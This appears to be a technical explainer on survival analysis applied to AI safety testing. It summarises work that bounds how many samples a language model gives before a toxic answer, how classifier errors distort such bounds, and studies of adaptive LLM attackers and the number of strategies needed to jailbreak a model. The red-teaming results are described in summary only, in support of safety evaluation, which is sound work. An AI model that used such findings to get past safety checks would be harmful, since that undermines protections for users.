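The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems apply from later dates. High-risk systems include those that assess a person's creditworthiness and many medical devices that use AI. The Act requires these systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy throughout their life, so drift is the provider's concern. In the instructions for use, providers must also state the level of accuracy and how they measured it.

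For systems that continue to learn after release, the Act also requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs affect later inputs, as could happen when a bank retrains its model on the loans the model approved. But these accuracy rules don't require a prediction interval, or coverage among the people a system selects. On their wording, a provider could report an average error measured only on the cases whose outcomes it observed.

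## Predicting how long a language model runs before an unsafe answer

In most of the examples so far, patients, loan officers and maintenance crews decide when observation stops, and the analyst has to work out how they decided. Someone testing a language model can choose the stopping point alone. The model's answers are partly random, so a prompt that gets a harmless answer the first time may get an offensive one the thousandth time. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Freidkin and colleagues, 2025) gives each prompt a lower predictive bound on the number of answers until the first unsafe one.

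Their target T is the position of the first unsafe answer when the model answers the same prompt repeatedly. If the first 36 answers are safe and the 37th is not, T is 37. An automatic check, called the audit, decides which answers are unsafe. T can be very large for a model that is rarely unsafe, and the researchers mention prompts that might need around 100 million answers before a violation becomes likely. A tester who stops after C answers records min(T, C) and knows C for every prompt, so the data are Type I censored.

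If the answers are independent and each has the same chance p of being unsafe, then

P(T ≥ t) = (1 − p)^(t − 1).

The number of answers up to and including the first unsafe one, T, follows a geometric distribution, the whole-number counterpart of the machines' constant failure rate. A prompt's probability of an unsafe answer, p, determines the whole distribution, including the long tail that censoring hides in other problems. The 10th percentile of T is ln(0.9)/ln(1 − p), rounded up, or roughly 0.105/p. For a prompt with one unsafe answer in 10,000, the correct 90% lower bound is 1,054 answers.

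### Censoring that the tester chooses

The tester sets the limit C before seeing any answers, using only the prompt and a random draw, so C gives no information about T beyond what the prompt gives. The tester also knows the probability of each possible limit, so each censoring weight is one over a known probability. Most methods for censored targets instead have to assume that censoring is conditionally independent and estimate the weights.

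Medicine has only a partial equivalent. *Budget-constrained Active Learning to Effectively De-censor Survival Data* (2025) studies which censored patients to follow for longer when money is limited. Five more years of follow-up might show that a patient censored at 2.4 years died of breast cancer at 3.5 years, or was still alive at 7.4. But she might also die of something else at 4.7 years, and her time of death from breast cancer would still be censored. Prompts do not drop out in this way, so only the budget limits how long they can be followed.

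### Spreading the budget over prompts

The naive method in the paper draws each limit from a geometric distribution with the same average for every prompt. Prompts that rarely fail need long runs, which they seldom get under this rule, so a few of them end up with huge weights. The optimized method uses a prediction of each prompt's risk instead:

1. Train a model to predict p from the text of the prompt, and convert p into percentiles of T.
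2. For each calibration prompt, set a run length equal to a percentile well above the one the final bound is likely to use. Cap it at a fixed number M.
3. Give each prompt a probability π of being tested. If it is drawn, sample answers up to the run length, stopping early at an unsafe one. Otherwise skip it.
4. Choose the probabilities that make the average weight 1/π as small as possible while the expected number of answers stays within the budget.

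Each prompt gets either a full run or no run, because a run too short to reach a candidate bound usually can't show whether the bound holds. Solving step 4 makes π proportional to one over the square root of the run length, capped at 1.

Suppose there are 1,000 calibration prompts and a budget of 150 answers per prompt. Half the prompts need runs of 100 answers to check a candidate bound, and half need 900. If 10% of prompts in each half would miss the bound, the methods compare as follows:

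| Method | Chance of a full run, short prompts | Chance of a full run, long prompts | Average weight | Typical error in the estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 52% | 0.2% | 205 | 14 points |
| Equal expected spending per prompt | 100% | 17% | 3.5 | 1.8 points |
| Optimized | 75% | 25% | 2.7 | 1.6 points |
| Unlimited budget | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.9 points |

Under the naive method only about one of the 500 long prompts gets a full run, and it then stands for about 400 others.

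### The calibration step and its guarantee

Calibration works like the adaptive thresholds of Gui and colleagues, except that the weights are known. The method therefore estimates the miss rate by dividing the total weight of the misses by the number of calibration prompts. In the example, the optimized weights are 4/3 for short prompts and 4 for long ones. If 36 short prompts and 12 long ones fail before their bounds, the estimated miss rate is (36 × 4/3 + 12 × 4)/1,000 = 9.6%, which is below the 10% that a 90% target allows.

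The guarantee is of the high-probability kind. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data, coverage is at least

1 − α − √((2γ² + 5) × ln(1/δ) / n),

where n is the number of calibration prompts and γ is the largest possible weight. It holds for any language model, any population of prompts and any audit, however badly the model in step 1 predicts. With 20,000 calibration prompts, 95% confidence and a largest weight of 2, a 90% target becomes a guarantee of about 86%. A largest weight of 10 lowers it to about 72%.

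The tester controls γ through the cap, because the largest weight is at most M divided by the average budget per prompt. A higher cap allows higher bounds but makes coverage less certain.

### The RealToxicityPrompts experiment

Davidov and colleagues tested the method on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 99,442 sentences for measuring toxic output. They gave Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, the first half of each sentence as a prompt to complete. A completion counted as unsafe if the Detoxify classifier gave it a toxicity score of at least 0.5.

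The prompts were split at random into 50% for training, 10% for validation, 20% (about 19,900 prompts) for calibration and 20% for testing. Each training prompt had 500 completions. The average budget ranged from 10 to 1,200 completions per calibration prompt. The largest weight was set at 2, so the cap was twice the average budget.

To measure coverage, the researchers sampled completions for each test prompt up to its bound, but never more than 2,400. This settled every case for the optimized method, whose bounds stayed within that limit. The bounds from the other two methods could be higher, so their coverage is known only as a range. The paper plots the results as curves over five runs and describes them without giving numerical values:

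| Method | Coverage (target 90%) | Average lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | Above the target | Too cautious |
| Naive | Below the target at small budgets, and erratic | Unreliable at small budgets |
| Optimized | Close to the target at every budget, with little variation | Rises with the budget, passes the uncalibrated bound and approaches the naive one |

Part of the rise comes from the cap, since at 10 completions per prompt no optimized bound could exceed 20, however safe the prompt. Useful bounds for safe prompts therefore require a lot of computation, although at the largest budget calibration took only about 1.8 hours on four graphics processors.

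All five runs used the same split of the data, so the small variation between them comes from the random sampling of completions, not the choice of calibration prompts. Varying the split hardly changed the results in a simulation with 100,000 invented prompts, most with a risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. In that simulation, the uncalibrated bounds were too high rather than too cautious.

### What a bound means for a service

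Suppose an app has a "tell me a joke" button that always sends the same prompt, and the 90% lower bound for that prompt is 1,000 answers. If the bound is exactly right for this prompt, about one answer in 9,500 is unsafe. What that means depends on how often people press the button:

| Answers per day | Chance of at least one unsafe answer that day | Expected unsafe answers per day |
|---|---|---|
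| 100 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 65% | 1 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.99% | 10.5 |

A popular app passes a bound of 1,000 answers within minutes. Even at 1,000 answers a day, the chance of an unsafe answer within a week is 52%.

The calculation also assumes more than the guarantee provides. Coverage is an average over prompts, and it limits how many prompts get an unsafe answer before their bound, but not how often those prompts get one. Suppose 1,000 prompts all have a bound of 1,000, overall coverage is 90%, and users send each prompt 1,000 times a day. If every prompt has the same risk, the service gives about 105 unsafe answers a day. If instead 50 of the prompts get an unsafe answer half the time, and the other 950 are safe enough to keep coverage at 90%, the service gives about 25,000 a day.

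Davidov and colleagues warn against grouping prompts by their bounds and expecting 90% coverage within each group. A service that skipped safety checks for the prompts with the highest bounds would be relying on that coverage. It is safer to add checks where the bound is low and keep monitoring the rest. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues study a monitor that scores outputs as the model produces them and raises an alarm when the score crosses a calibrated threshold.

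### Errors in the audit

The target is the first answer that the classifier flags, which may not be the first that a person would call unsafe. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the correct 90% bound is only 106 even for a perfectly safe prompt. Missed unsafe answers are more dangerous. If the classifier catches only half of the unsafe answers, the real risk is twice the measured risk, and a bound that holds 90% of the time by the classifier's count actually holds only 81% of the time. Davidov and colleagues treated Detoxify's labels as the truth because people couldn't label millions of completions, and they acknowledge this limitation. A tester could have people check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged answers, but unsafe answers are so rare that the unflagged sample would have to be large.

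### Prompts unlike the calibration prompts

The guarantee also requires new prompts to come from the same population as the calibration prompts. The Allen Institute for AI describes RealToxicityPrompts as a set of sentence snippets from the web. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a chat service, where people ask questions and continue a conversation. A service could calibrate on its own traffic, but would have to recalibrate as the traffic drifts or the language model changes.

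Users who search for failures break the condition on purpose. Suppose 1% of prompts get an unsafe answer half the time. These prompts lower coverage by at most one percentage point, but a user who finds one needs only two tries on average to get an unsafe answer. Davidov and colleagues exclude such attacks and study ordinary use.

*Adaptive Adversaries* tested language models in 21 scenarios against attackers that were also language models and could change their approach after each reply. Attacks succeeded in 0% to 1% of cases on the first attempt and in 8.3% to 19.0% within 15 rounds. Repetition alone could account for much of this increase, since a constant 1% chance per round gives a 14% chance of at least one success over 15 rounds. But three attackers together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so calibrating on one attacker's prompts may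 not protect against another's.

### Later work on attackers and agents

Other researchers apply survival analysis to attacks. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) counts how many attack strategies a tester tries before one succeeds, and censors the count when the strategies run out. It estimates the share of scenarios that remain unbroken after each number of strategies with the Kaplan–Meier method, which multiplies the survival rates at each step. Because censoring happens only at the end, the estimate equals the observed share and needs no assumption about censoring. Topol (2026) estimates similar curves for three language models, along with factors that make an attack more likely to succeed. These curves describe a model's average resistance and don't give a bound for a particular prompt.

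Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent*, adapt the budget method to agents, language models that work through a task in many steps. Before an agent starts a task, they aim to put an upper bound on the number of steps it needs to succeed. Tasks arrive one at a time, and the method adjusts its bounds after each one, so it can follow gradual changes.

The tester runs each task up to its bound with a known probability and otherwise doesn't run it. Suppose that probability is a quarter, and a model predicts an 8% chance that the task will outlast its bound. The method then records one of three error signals:

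- 0.08 if the tester skips the task
- −0.24 if the agent finishes within the bound
- 3.76 if it does not

The signal averages to the true miss rate even if the 8% prediction is wrong, and a good prediction makes the signal less noisy. A signal above the target miss rate lengthens future bounds, and one below it shortens them.

The experiments covered software tasks, medical document searches and instruction-following, with a 90% coverage target. Uncalibrated bounds were too short. Using only the weights made the bounds longer than necessary, while the full method came close to 90% with shorter bounds. The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With 1,000 tasks, if some have only a one in ten chance of a run, the allowance for sampling error alone lowers the guaranteed coverage by about 25 percentage points at 95% confidence.

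Lotan and colleagues suggest using the same approach to predict the number of steps before an agent breaks a safety rule, but warn that the result would not be a complete certificate of safety. If more than one in ten of an agent's tasks would never finish, no finite upper bound can have 90% coverage. This problem didn't arise in the software experiment because its target was the length of a recorded run, which is always finite.
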